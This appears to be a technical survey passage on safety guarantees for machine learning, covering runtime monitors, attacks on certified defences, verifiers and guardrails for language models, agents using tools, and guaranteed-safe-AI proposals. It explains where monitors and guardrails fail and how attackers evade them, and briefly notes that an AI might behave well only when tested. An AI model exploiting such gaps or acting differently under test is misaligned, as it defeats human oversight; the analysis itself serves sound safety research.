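Conditions that nobody listed are harder still, because testers don't know to count their violations. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. With no prior knowledge of its reliability, they put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a team's lists of conditions turned out to be complete for ten earlier systems, the eleventh list would have an 11/12 probability of being complete by this formula, and about an 8 per cent chance of missing something.

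### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in use and triggers a fallback when a condition seems to have failed. Some conditions are easy to monitor. Checking whether a speed reading is below 50 km/h takes one comparison, and the result can be wrong only if the reading is. Checking whether an image resembles the training images is much harder.

If a monitor misses an unfamiliar input, the theorem remains true but guarantees nothing about the network's answer, and the fallback stays off because the system treats the input as normal. If unfamiliar inputs appear during one hour in 10,000 and the monitor misses a tenth of them, the system runs without a guarantee or a fallback during one hour in 100,000. Engineers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to measure the monitor's miss rate, but they can collect only the kinds they have thought of.

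Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The position monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the ranges for a normal approach. The image monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The internal monitor compared values inside the network with those from correct detections in training.

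The first two columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of accepted images that the network got wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
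| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the network's mistakes, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so, and the answers they accepted were only slightly more reliable than without them. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left mistakes on 12.0 per cent of all images, compared with 10.5 per cent for the monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise found some support for an earlier suggestion that monitors that check a network's inputs may do no better than chance.

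In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With strong random noise, the image monitor rejected every image that the network got wrong. With medium frosted blur, the network got 38.6 per cent of images wrong, and the monitor accepted most of these (32.7 per cent of all images). The system's stated operating conditions also included clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset had no weather records, so the position monitor couldn't check these conditions and they remained assumptions.

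Some monitors use the network's own confidence. *TRIM* (2026) points out that this can fail when a detector misses an object completely, because the monitor may have no confidence score to check. *Science of Safe AI* says monitoring is hard in general because the correct answer isn't available while the system is running.

False alarms also affect safety. The three monitors together wrongly rejected 31 per cent of all images. A landing system that did this would keep handing control back to the pilot. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

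### Adversaries

The testing rule and conformal prediction give statistical guarantees only for inputs that arrive by chance from the same source as the test data, so they don't cover inputs an attacker chooses. In the table of day and night frames, an attacker who wants the car to misjudge a distance can wait until dark. Three billion random trials without a failure are also weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can use the network's weights to search for an input that makes it fail.

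Monitors offer limited protection. An attacker can change an image so slightly that its brightness and saturation stay normal, and the image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested would probably accept it.

A guarantee that covers most of an input range has a similar weakness. The certificate for Corsi and colleagues' robot allows the safety module to break the rules in up to 0.5 per cent of the certified region. They prove that if the module stays within this limit, the robot's rate of violations is at most

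0.005 × D × (certified share of the input range),

where D measures how concentrated the robot's time is in its most visited situations. If it spends its time evenly across the whole range, D is 1, and with 77.1 per cent of the range certified, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. If somebody arranges the furniture so that the robot keeps meeting the same few situations, D might be 100, and the limit rises to 39 per cent. The actual rate could be much lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out frequent violations.

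Proofs that cover every input in a set are much stronger against attackers, because they hold no matter who chose the input. To get around such a proof, an attacker has to break one of its conditions. The tanh limit in Corsi and colleagues' robot holds whatever image or instruction an attacker supplies. The condition that the LiDAR reports true distances is easier to attack, because nothing in the robot enforces or checks it. Engineers may have measured that such a condition fails by chance in only one hour in 10,000, but an attacker who knows how to break it can do so at any time.

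## Language models: guarantees relative to a prompt, an oracle or a distribution

Attackers have more freedom with language models than with robots, because anyone can type anything into a chat window. Researchers have proved guarantees about these models, but only by fixing something in advance, such as the prompt, the source of the prompts or the topic of the replies, and each guarantee no longer applies when the fixed part changes.

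### Why text needs a different kind of specification

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, but the numbers are only labels, so token 5,000 is no closer in meaning to token 5,001 than to any other. Counting changed words is also a poor way to measure how much the meaning has changed. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take twelve tablets a day" differ by one word, but the second could kill someone. "The usual dose is a pair of pills daily" shares almost no words with the first but means the same thing.

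A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and a verifier can put an ε-ball around that list. But nearly every point in the ball corresponds to no token, and the ball may not contain any other word. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a workable and meaningful neighbourhood for text as an open problem.

Specifying the output is even harder. Robustness only requires an image classifier to keep the same label when the image changes slightly, but people want a language model to avoid harmful responses, and nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmful". For example, a reply containing someone's email address can be harmless if it goes to that person and dangerous if it goes to a stalker.

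Researchers therefore use an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a response counts as acceptable. It may be a list of banned words, a program that scans code for known mistakes, or another neural network. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that every safety evaluation has to choose an oracle, including ordinary benchmarks, and that their own guarantees hold only relative to theirs. For any oracle,

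P(harmful response) ≤ P(oracle rejects it) + P(harmful, but oracle accepts it).

A proof can limit only the first term, the share of responses that the oracle rejects. The second term, the share that are harmful but accepted, is part of the specification gap, and people have to estimate it by reading responses. If a proof limits rejected responses to 0.1 per cent but 2 per cent of all responses are harmful ones that the oracle accepts, the limit on harmful responses is 2.1 per cent, and a better verifier could lower it only to 2 per cent.

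### One prompt and one oracle

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. It gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens, so nobody can check them all.

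Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, explores the most probable ones first. It keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly takes the most probable one it hasn't resolved. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is finished, BEAVER asks the oracle. At every moment,

lower bound = total probability of the responses the oracle has accepted,

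upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses the oracle has rejected.

The true probability of an acceptable response always lies between the two, because everything unresolved could still turn out either way.

In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, somebody asks a model for a command that lists files. The oracle rejects any response containing `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of a system password file. The model begins with `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12 and something else with 0.13. BEAVER expands `ls` first and finds that the response ends there with probability 0.18 and continues with `-la` with probability 0.36. It goes on until every unresolved item has a probability of at most 0.08. Only four of its steps change the bounds:

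| Finished response | Probability | Oracle | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | accepts | 0.30 | 1 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | accepts | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | accepts | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | rejects | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable response is certain to be between 0.58 and 0.91. BEAVER can tighten this range because a response beginning with `rm` or `chmod` stays unacceptable whatever follows. Rejecting both at once removes 0.12 + 0.05 of probability, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier that expands one partial response per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

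The current version of the work reports tests of five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad responses. The models had to complete email addresses from the archive of the company Enron, continue C or C++ code just before an insecure line, or finish a sentence likely to turn toxic. A prompt counts as risky if the oracle would reject more than 10 per cent of the model's responses, and otherwise as safe. If the bounds are too far apart to show which is true, the prompt remains unclassified.

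| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Compared with a verifier based on random sampling, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts for toxicity, 1.2 times as many for insecure code, and about the same number for email addresses.

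The 7.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because the sampling verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the different responses it draws. A particular 32-token response is usually very improbable, so the total grows slowly. Most evaluators would instead count the toxic responses. If seven out of ten sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is almost certainly above 10 per cent, since a rate of 10 per cent would produce seven or more in about one of every 110,000 samples of ten. For prompts this bad, BEAVER's advantage over counting is that its answer doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

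BEAVER's certificates of safety are much weaker than its certificates of risk. A "safe" prompt may still get an unacceptable response one time in ten. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, an average of 22 per cent of the probability remained unresolved. Searching ten times deeper took about seven times as many runs and reduced this only to 18 per cent. Certifying at most one bad response in a million would require resolving all but a millionth of the probability. Part of the difficulty is that a model can word a refusal in many ways, each of them improbable.

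The guarantees also cover only responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens, a sentence or two, and only when tokens are sampled from the model's raw probabilities (temperature 1). The oracle's errors also carry over to the guarantees. The email oracle rejects any of 3,294 listed addresses, whoever they belong to, but accepts a real private address that isn't on the list.

The strongest claim BEAVER supports is a lower or upper bound on how often the oracle rejects a model's responses to a given prompt, for given weights and settings. The lower bound is useful on its own, because a proof that a model writes insecure code for a prompt at least 30 per cent of the time is a good reason not to release it. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation.

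In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can never show that a model is safe. They search the same kind of tree, but use the model's internal activations to steer towards harmful responses, and add up the probabilities of those they find. For one prompt, they prove that the probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Their upper limit of 5.2 per cent, about 120,000 times higher, comes from ordinary sampling and holds only with 95 per cent confidence.

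Some of the lower bounds are as small as 10⁻³⁴. If the true probability were that low, a system that had answered a billion times a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given a harmful response. The search is still useful because it finds bad responses that random sampling missed, and developers can use these in further training. But several of the oracles were lists of three banned terms, so a response that mentions one of those terms in a warning counts as harmful.

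Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt. Their version certified 51 as risky and none as safe, while BEAVER certified 92 as risky and 43 as safe.

### A distribution of prompts

Users send many different prompts, so a company would rather know how a model behaves across all of them. The company can draw a random sample of prompts, examine each one, and use statistics to extend the result to the whole source they came from.

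Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from collections of 4,096 to 10,000. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the email prompts in the collection are risky for each of the five models. The result for each sampled prompt is proved, and only the step from the sample to the collection is statistical. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

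Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, give an upper bound instead, which is what a safety claim needs. They measure the risk of a response with a guardrail model, a network trained to recognise unsafe text:

risk = 1 − the guardrail's probability that the response is safe.

Kang and colleagues run the system on a sample of prompts, average the risk and add a margin for sampling error, much as Hoeffding's inequality does. If the average risk on 500 prompts is 5 per cent, C-SafeGen gives 95 per cent confidence that the average risk over the whole source of prompts is at most about 8 per cent. They also use the method in reverse, to find settings that keep the average risk below a chosen target. In tests on two collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the measured risk stayed below the 10 per cent target.

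Their theorem limits the average risk across responses, not the risk of each one. An average of 8 per cent may mean that every response carries a small risk, or that about one in 12 is plainly dangerous and the rest are fine.

A more serious weakness is that, in the standard set-up, the same guardrail filters the text and afterwards measures the risk. The system Kang and colleagues certify uses the guardrail to check its text during generation, and when the guardrail flags a passage, the system goes back and generates another. Any kind of harm the guardrail can't detect gets through the filter and then counts as almost no risk. De Millo and colleagues warned about this lack of independence between program and specification. A second guardrail, or people reading a sample of responses, would measure the risk better.

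A C-SafeGen certificate lets a company claim that, for prompts from the same source as its sample, its guardrail's average score is probably below a stated limit. That average is reasonable to track for ordinary traffic, but the certificate doesn't cover a change in the users or someone who keeps trying prompts until one works.

### A region of internal activations

Companies often screen prompts and responses with a guardrail classifier, which gives each text a harm score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues describe where harmful texts end up inside the classifier, rather than describing the texts themselves. The classifier's last layer receives each text as a single list of numbers. They computed these lists for 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around them, and asked whether the score exceeds the threshold everywhere in the box.

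This question is easy to answer exactly, because the last layer only computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner, which can be found directly. For example, if x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the sum 2x₁ − x₂ has its lowest value, 0.2, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8.

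Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried a single large box and several smaller ones. Every specification had a counterexample, a point in a box that the classifier would not flag.

This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all the texts includes these, so it was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same mistakes. The other points in a box may not correspond to any text. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a counterexample back into words, so a counterexample alone doesn't show that a user could get a harmful text past the classifier.

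A success would also have meant little for the Llama classifier. When the researchers drew its box from 9,900 texts, only 23 per cent of 100 other toxic texts fell inside. They attribute this to the way the larger model spreads out its representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. On any given dimension, a new text from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so if they were independent, only 44 per cent of new texts would fall inside the box. With 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, the figure would be 86 per cent, and the GPT-2 box captured 83 per cent.

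The Llama classifier itself flagged all 100 of the new toxic texts, although the researchers had used the same texts to choose its threshold. It was the best of the three classifiers and also the hardest to describe with a box.

They also fitted Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions to the toxic texts and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier flags. The share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. These figures apply to the fitted distributions, whereas BERT flagged 86 of the 100 real toxic texts. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its certified share to 100 per cent, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

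If a box did pass, a company could claim that its classifier blocks every text whose internal representation lies in the box. But checking whether a particular text's representation lies there requires running nearly the whole classifier, and the company could then just use the classifier's score. The claim would be valuable only if someone could show that harmful texts in general fall in the box, which the method does not prove. Kezins and colleagues verify only the last layer, and only for toxicity.

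### Random changes to the prompt

Randomized smoothing, described earlier for images, has a counterpart for text called SmoothLLM. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response consistent with the majority. The idea is that text designed to manipulate a model often stops working after a few typing errors, while an ordinary request remains understandable.

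The image certificate holds for every change within the radius, but SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. Attacks succeeded much less often as more characters changed, but the success rate levelled off above zero, at 1.3 or 4.3 per cent in the curves fitted for Llama 2, depending on how the characters were changed.

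They therefore replace "always fails" with "still works with probability at most s". The probability that one altered copy defeats the attack is then at least

α = (1 − s) × P(at least k of the attack's characters change).

Take one of their settings: a prompt of 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack, with 24 random characters changed and k = 6. At least six of the changes hit the attack with probability 0.978. If s is 5 per cent, α is 0.93. The defence takes ten copies and succeeds if at least five of them defeat the attack, which makes the guarantee look excellent. But it depends heavily on s:

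| Chance s that the attack survives the changes | Guaranteed chance that the defence works |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.998% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 3% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate s from the average success of attacks they tested. If the average is 5 per cent because every attack survives one change in 20, voting works very well and the defence stops 99.998 per cent of attacks. But the average would also be 5 per cent if one attack in 20 survived nearly every change and the rest survived none. Voting would then do nothing against the attacks that survive, and the defence would stop only 95 per cent. An attacker can also look for attacks that survive more changes, which raises s without changing anything the defender measured.

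So the certificate supports a claim about attacks that are at least as fragile as the tested ones, and it can help a company decide how many copies to run. It does not guarantee protection against a new kind of attack.

A proof that needs no such assumption exists for a very small model. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that can prove that a model's output stays the same no matter what text someone adds to a fixed prompt, up to a set length, and tests it on a single-layer transformer. Even for a large model, such a proof would not show that the unchanging output was good.

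### Every prompt, for a limited range of topics

A bank or health service may want a chatbot that discusses only its own business. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for such systems that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide never sees the user's prompt. The main model L proposes a response y to the prompt x, and the system compares two probabilities: L(y|x), the probability that the main model gives y in reply to x, and G(y), the probability that the guide would write y unprompted. It accepts a response of N tokens only if

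L(y|x) ≤ cᴺ · G(y),

where c is a limit the developers choose. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

In one try, the system gives the response y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Either way, the probability is at most cᴺ · G(y). With T tries, it is at most T · cᴺ · G(y). This guaranteed limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise it.

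Suppose the main model gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is on the permitted topic and 0.01 if it is not. With c = 5, the on-topic response passes because the main model's probability for each token is 2 times the guide's, and the off-topic response fails because it is 10 times the guide's. An attacker might find a prompt that lowers the main model's probability for the off-topic response enough for it to pass. The system would still give that response with probability at most (5 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ per try.

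The limit applies to one exact response, but a great many responses are forbidden. Adding up the limits for all forbidden 20-token responses gives T · 5²⁰ times the guide's total probability of writing any of them. Since 5²⁰ is about 10¹⁴, that total probability would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁴ for the sum to be a useful limit, and nobody can measure a probability that small by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable. They instead certify the worst single response, using a finite set of examples to represent all forbidden responses.

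They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for an example company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so the limit allows one particular response about 0.3 times a year on average. If the company is worried about 1,000 different responses, each with that limit, the total could be about 300 a year.

The guide also measures only whether a response resembles text on the permitted topic. Dangerous medical advice can closely resemble good medical advice, so a certified health chatbot may still give it. The company can claim that no prompt will make its system produce, for example, a particular paragraph about tax fraud more often than a tiny stated rate. This claim is narrow, but it holds against every attacker as long as the system runs as described.

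### Proofs built on an understanding of the model

The methods above treat most of the model as a black box. Other researchers use mechanistic interpretability to make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's weights compute. Gross and colleagues introduced these "compact proofs" in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

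"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list. Suppose the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million, would prove its exact accuracy. A proof can take less computation if it uses the fact that the model looks mostly at the largest number and copies it. One can check how strongly the model prefers one number to another for each of the 4,096 pairs, and derive from this a limit on how often it gets lists of four wrong.

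*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a program takes the model's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a proved lower bound on the model's accuracy. Better explanations make it possible to prove tighter bounds with less computation, so the size of the proof and the tightness of the bound together measure an explanation's quality.

The main obstacle is that an explanation never accounts for all of the weights. The unexplained part looks like noise and may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case at each step, so the errors compound, much as interval bounds get looser with depth. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, but those estimates would not be guarantees.

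*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work extended these proofs to models that do modular addition (as on a clock face) and more general operations of the same kind. The paper identifies having to write each proof by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models. AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so this bottleneck may not last, but errors would still compound.

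*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more local approach. It certifies that statements about a transformer's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, hold for all small changes around one input. For example, it can certify that the same few tokens keep the highest weights. A researcher can use this to check whether an observation about one sentence is a fluke, but it doesn't show that attending to those tokens makes the response safe.

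Compact proofs can show that a particular small model gets at least a stated share of all inputs right on a task with a known correct answer. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on an oracle or an estimate of the input distribution. But nobody has a comparable proof for a task like "give safe advice", which has no exact definition of a right answer.

### Long conversations

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt. A certificate for the opening prompt covers only the first reply, and the number of possible continuations grows with every turn.

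The thoughts a reasoning model writes out before answering can change whether a prompt is risky. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of thought for each of ten prompts per task and ran BEAVER on the answers. With one model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Reading the chain was not a reliable check. Among chains whose drafted code passed the oracle, 22 per cent for one model and 49 per cent for another led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line.

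Small risks also add up over a conversation. If each reply is unacceptable with probability at most δ, whatever came before it, a conversation with n replies contains an unacceptable one with probability at most nδ. To keep this bound to 1 per cent over 20 replies, δ must be at most 0.05 per cent. BEAVER's threshold for a safe prompt is 10 per cent. If each of 20 replies had that chance of being unacceptable, independently of the others, 88 per cent of conversations would contain at least one unacceptable reply.

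The difficult part is covering "whatever came before it". VALID does this because its limit holds for every prompt, and a prompt can include the whole conversation so far. But a harmful plan can be spread over several replies, each acceptable alone, and an oracle that reads one response at a time will not detect it. The SmoothLLM certificate assumes a single prompt, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite studies in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

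Wadhwa and colleagues mention recent statistical certificates for risks in multi-turn conversations. Such certificates can be informative about conversations like those in the sample. They may not hold for a determined user who adapts each message to the last reply, because that user's conversations are not drawn the same way.

### Models that act through tools

When a model can run commands, send emails or buy things, the oracle would have to evaluate the effects of the model's output. The command `rm -rf /home` does no harm on a chat screen, little on a temporary copy of a machine and a great deal on a company's server, so an oracle that checks only the command cannot distinguish these cases. The oracle in the file-listing example also accepts commands that destroy a file by overwriting it, because they contain none of the banned words.

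Tools also create a closed loop, like the one between a controller and an aircraft. The model changes a file or opens a web page, and the result becomes part of its next prompt. Later prompts therefore depend on the model's earlier actions, and a sample collected with an older version of the model may no longer represent them. Some prompts also include web pages and emails written by strangers who may want to mislead the model. Statistical certificates exist for how agents choose among tools, but an agent can choose a sensible tool and still use it badly. As with ACAS Xu, a sequence of decisions can be harmful even when each decision meets its guarantee.

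Tools make specification easier in one respect. "No file outside this folder changes" can be defined formally, whereas "the response is harmless" has no formal definition. Engineers can have the operating system enforce the file rule by blocking any change outside the folder, whatever the model writes. Like the tanh limit in Corsi and colleagues' robot, this condition holds without any theorem about the model. The model can still ruin files inside the folder or, if it has permission to send email, send them to the wrong person.

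## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and their critics

An operating system can stop a language model from changing files outside one folder, whatever the model writes. Some researchers want similar protection against far more powerful AI systems, such as ones that run a power grid. Under their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, an AI system could act only after a separate program had checked a proof that its actions were safe. Critics mostly accept that a computer could check such proofs, but doubt that anyone can correctly write down what needs to be proved.

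### World model, specification and verifier

The standard account of the idea is by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. By their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes in the world model are acceptable.
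- The verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model lets a specification cover consequences as well as outputs. For example, a specification could forbid the loss of anyone's files instead of banning commands such as `rm -rf /home`.

The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many outcomes rather than too few. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts. A verifier here may check a neural network or only the AI's output, such as a plan. In the second case, the AI can be a black box of any size.

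Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
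| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

At level 5 for world models, there is no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A level 10 verifier also gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition is looser, since it also allows estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time and so may be wrong when somebody has to act on them.

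One system can score very differently on the three scales. Katz and colleagues' proof about a taxiing aircraft used a sound verifier, which is level 9 on the verifier scale, but a trained network stood in for the camera, which is level 1 on the world model scale. Using a sound verifier does not make up for the weak model of the camera.

### The case for requiring proof

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

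Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This history is good evidence for using mathematical models but weaker evidence for requiring proofs, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and material tests.

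In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-authored the framework, made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws, and that a sufficiently capable AI will find and exploit them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal that starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs based on physics, including a proof that each device reveals any tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted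 area.

Omohundro's argument is convincing for software that has to withstand a capable attacker. But it shows at most that proofs are necessary there, not that they are enough. To show that proof is the only way to control AI, Tegmark and Omohundro would also have to rule out every way of building an AI that doesn't look for flaws to exploit.

### A worked example: balancing a small grid

Supporters often suggest power grids as a suitable use. Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand, and they already have good models of their equipment. Suppose an AI system plans an island's electricity supply half an hour at a time. (The numbers here are invented.) For the next half-hour, it expects demand of 500 MW, to be met by 100 MW from wind and 400 MW from power stations. A battery covers any shortfall.

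The world model allows demand to be anywhere from 480 to 520 MW and wind power anywhere from 80 to 120 MW. It also allows one power station to fail, and the largest supplies 60 MW. The specification is that the battery can cover the shortfall in every case the world model allows. The verifier works out the worst case:

520 − 80 − (400 − 60) = 100 MW.

A plan passes if it keeps enough charge in the battery to supply 100 MW for the whole half-hour. If the AI proposes to sell some of the stored energy and keep only enough for 70 MW, the verifier rejects the plan and returns the worst case as a counterexample. A program called a gatekeeper then stops the plan from reaching the grid, and nobody has to understand how the AI came up with it.

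If experts have audited the ranges, this world model is at about level 3. The specification is also at level 3, and the verifier is at level 10 because anyone can check the sum. A real grid would need a much larger model that included power line capacity and changes that happen within seconds.

The guarantee lapses if a second station fails or demand reaches 540 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe in the model meets the specification for n steps with probability at least

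(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 17,520 half-hours. The formula guarantees only a 17 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure if ε is one in 10,000, and a 98 per cent chance if ε is one in a million. But by the testing rule described earlier, showing that ε is as low as one in a million would take about three million half-hours, or 171 years, without a violation.

The engineers could make violations rarer by widening the model to cover more station failures. If it allows two 60 MW stations to fail together, the battery must be able to supply 160 MW. If it allows every station to fail, the battery must supply 440 MW. A wider model is more likely to be true, but if the engineers widen it too far, no affordable plan passes.

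### Can the physical world be modelled well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could use. He added that nobody can measure the starting conditions of most real situations in enough detail to apply such rules.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. This doesn't help much in practice, because deriving world models from basic physics would be immensely complex to compute, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Another critic pointed out that engineers move between levels of description using approximations that work only for particular purposes, and that they often find these by experiment. An engineer's model of a power station may be excellent,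 but the evidence for it comes mostly from measurement.

A better reply came in 2025 from Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, who argued that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the temperature. The grid model likewise gives a range for the wind, so the engineers don't need to know the state of the atmosphere. This answers Dickson wherever engineers can find ranges wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, doubts that they can find such ranges for any system that matters.

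DNA synthesis is a harder case. Dickson argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body molecule by molecule. Ammann suggested checking each protein that a sequence codes for against the proteins on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the sequence if any of them could help a virus enter those cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann conceded that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only viruses that infect humans, so one that attacks wheat could pass.

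Omohundro proposes having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and proving only that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much narrower claim, because the board's experts decide which sequences are safe. It is still worth proving, and people can design the machine with the proof in mind.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's model may also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can audit.

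Proponents also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to build world models, but it supports only the claim that guaranteed safe AI is no worse off than its alternatives, not that it can guarantee safety.

### Moving the problem into the model and the specification

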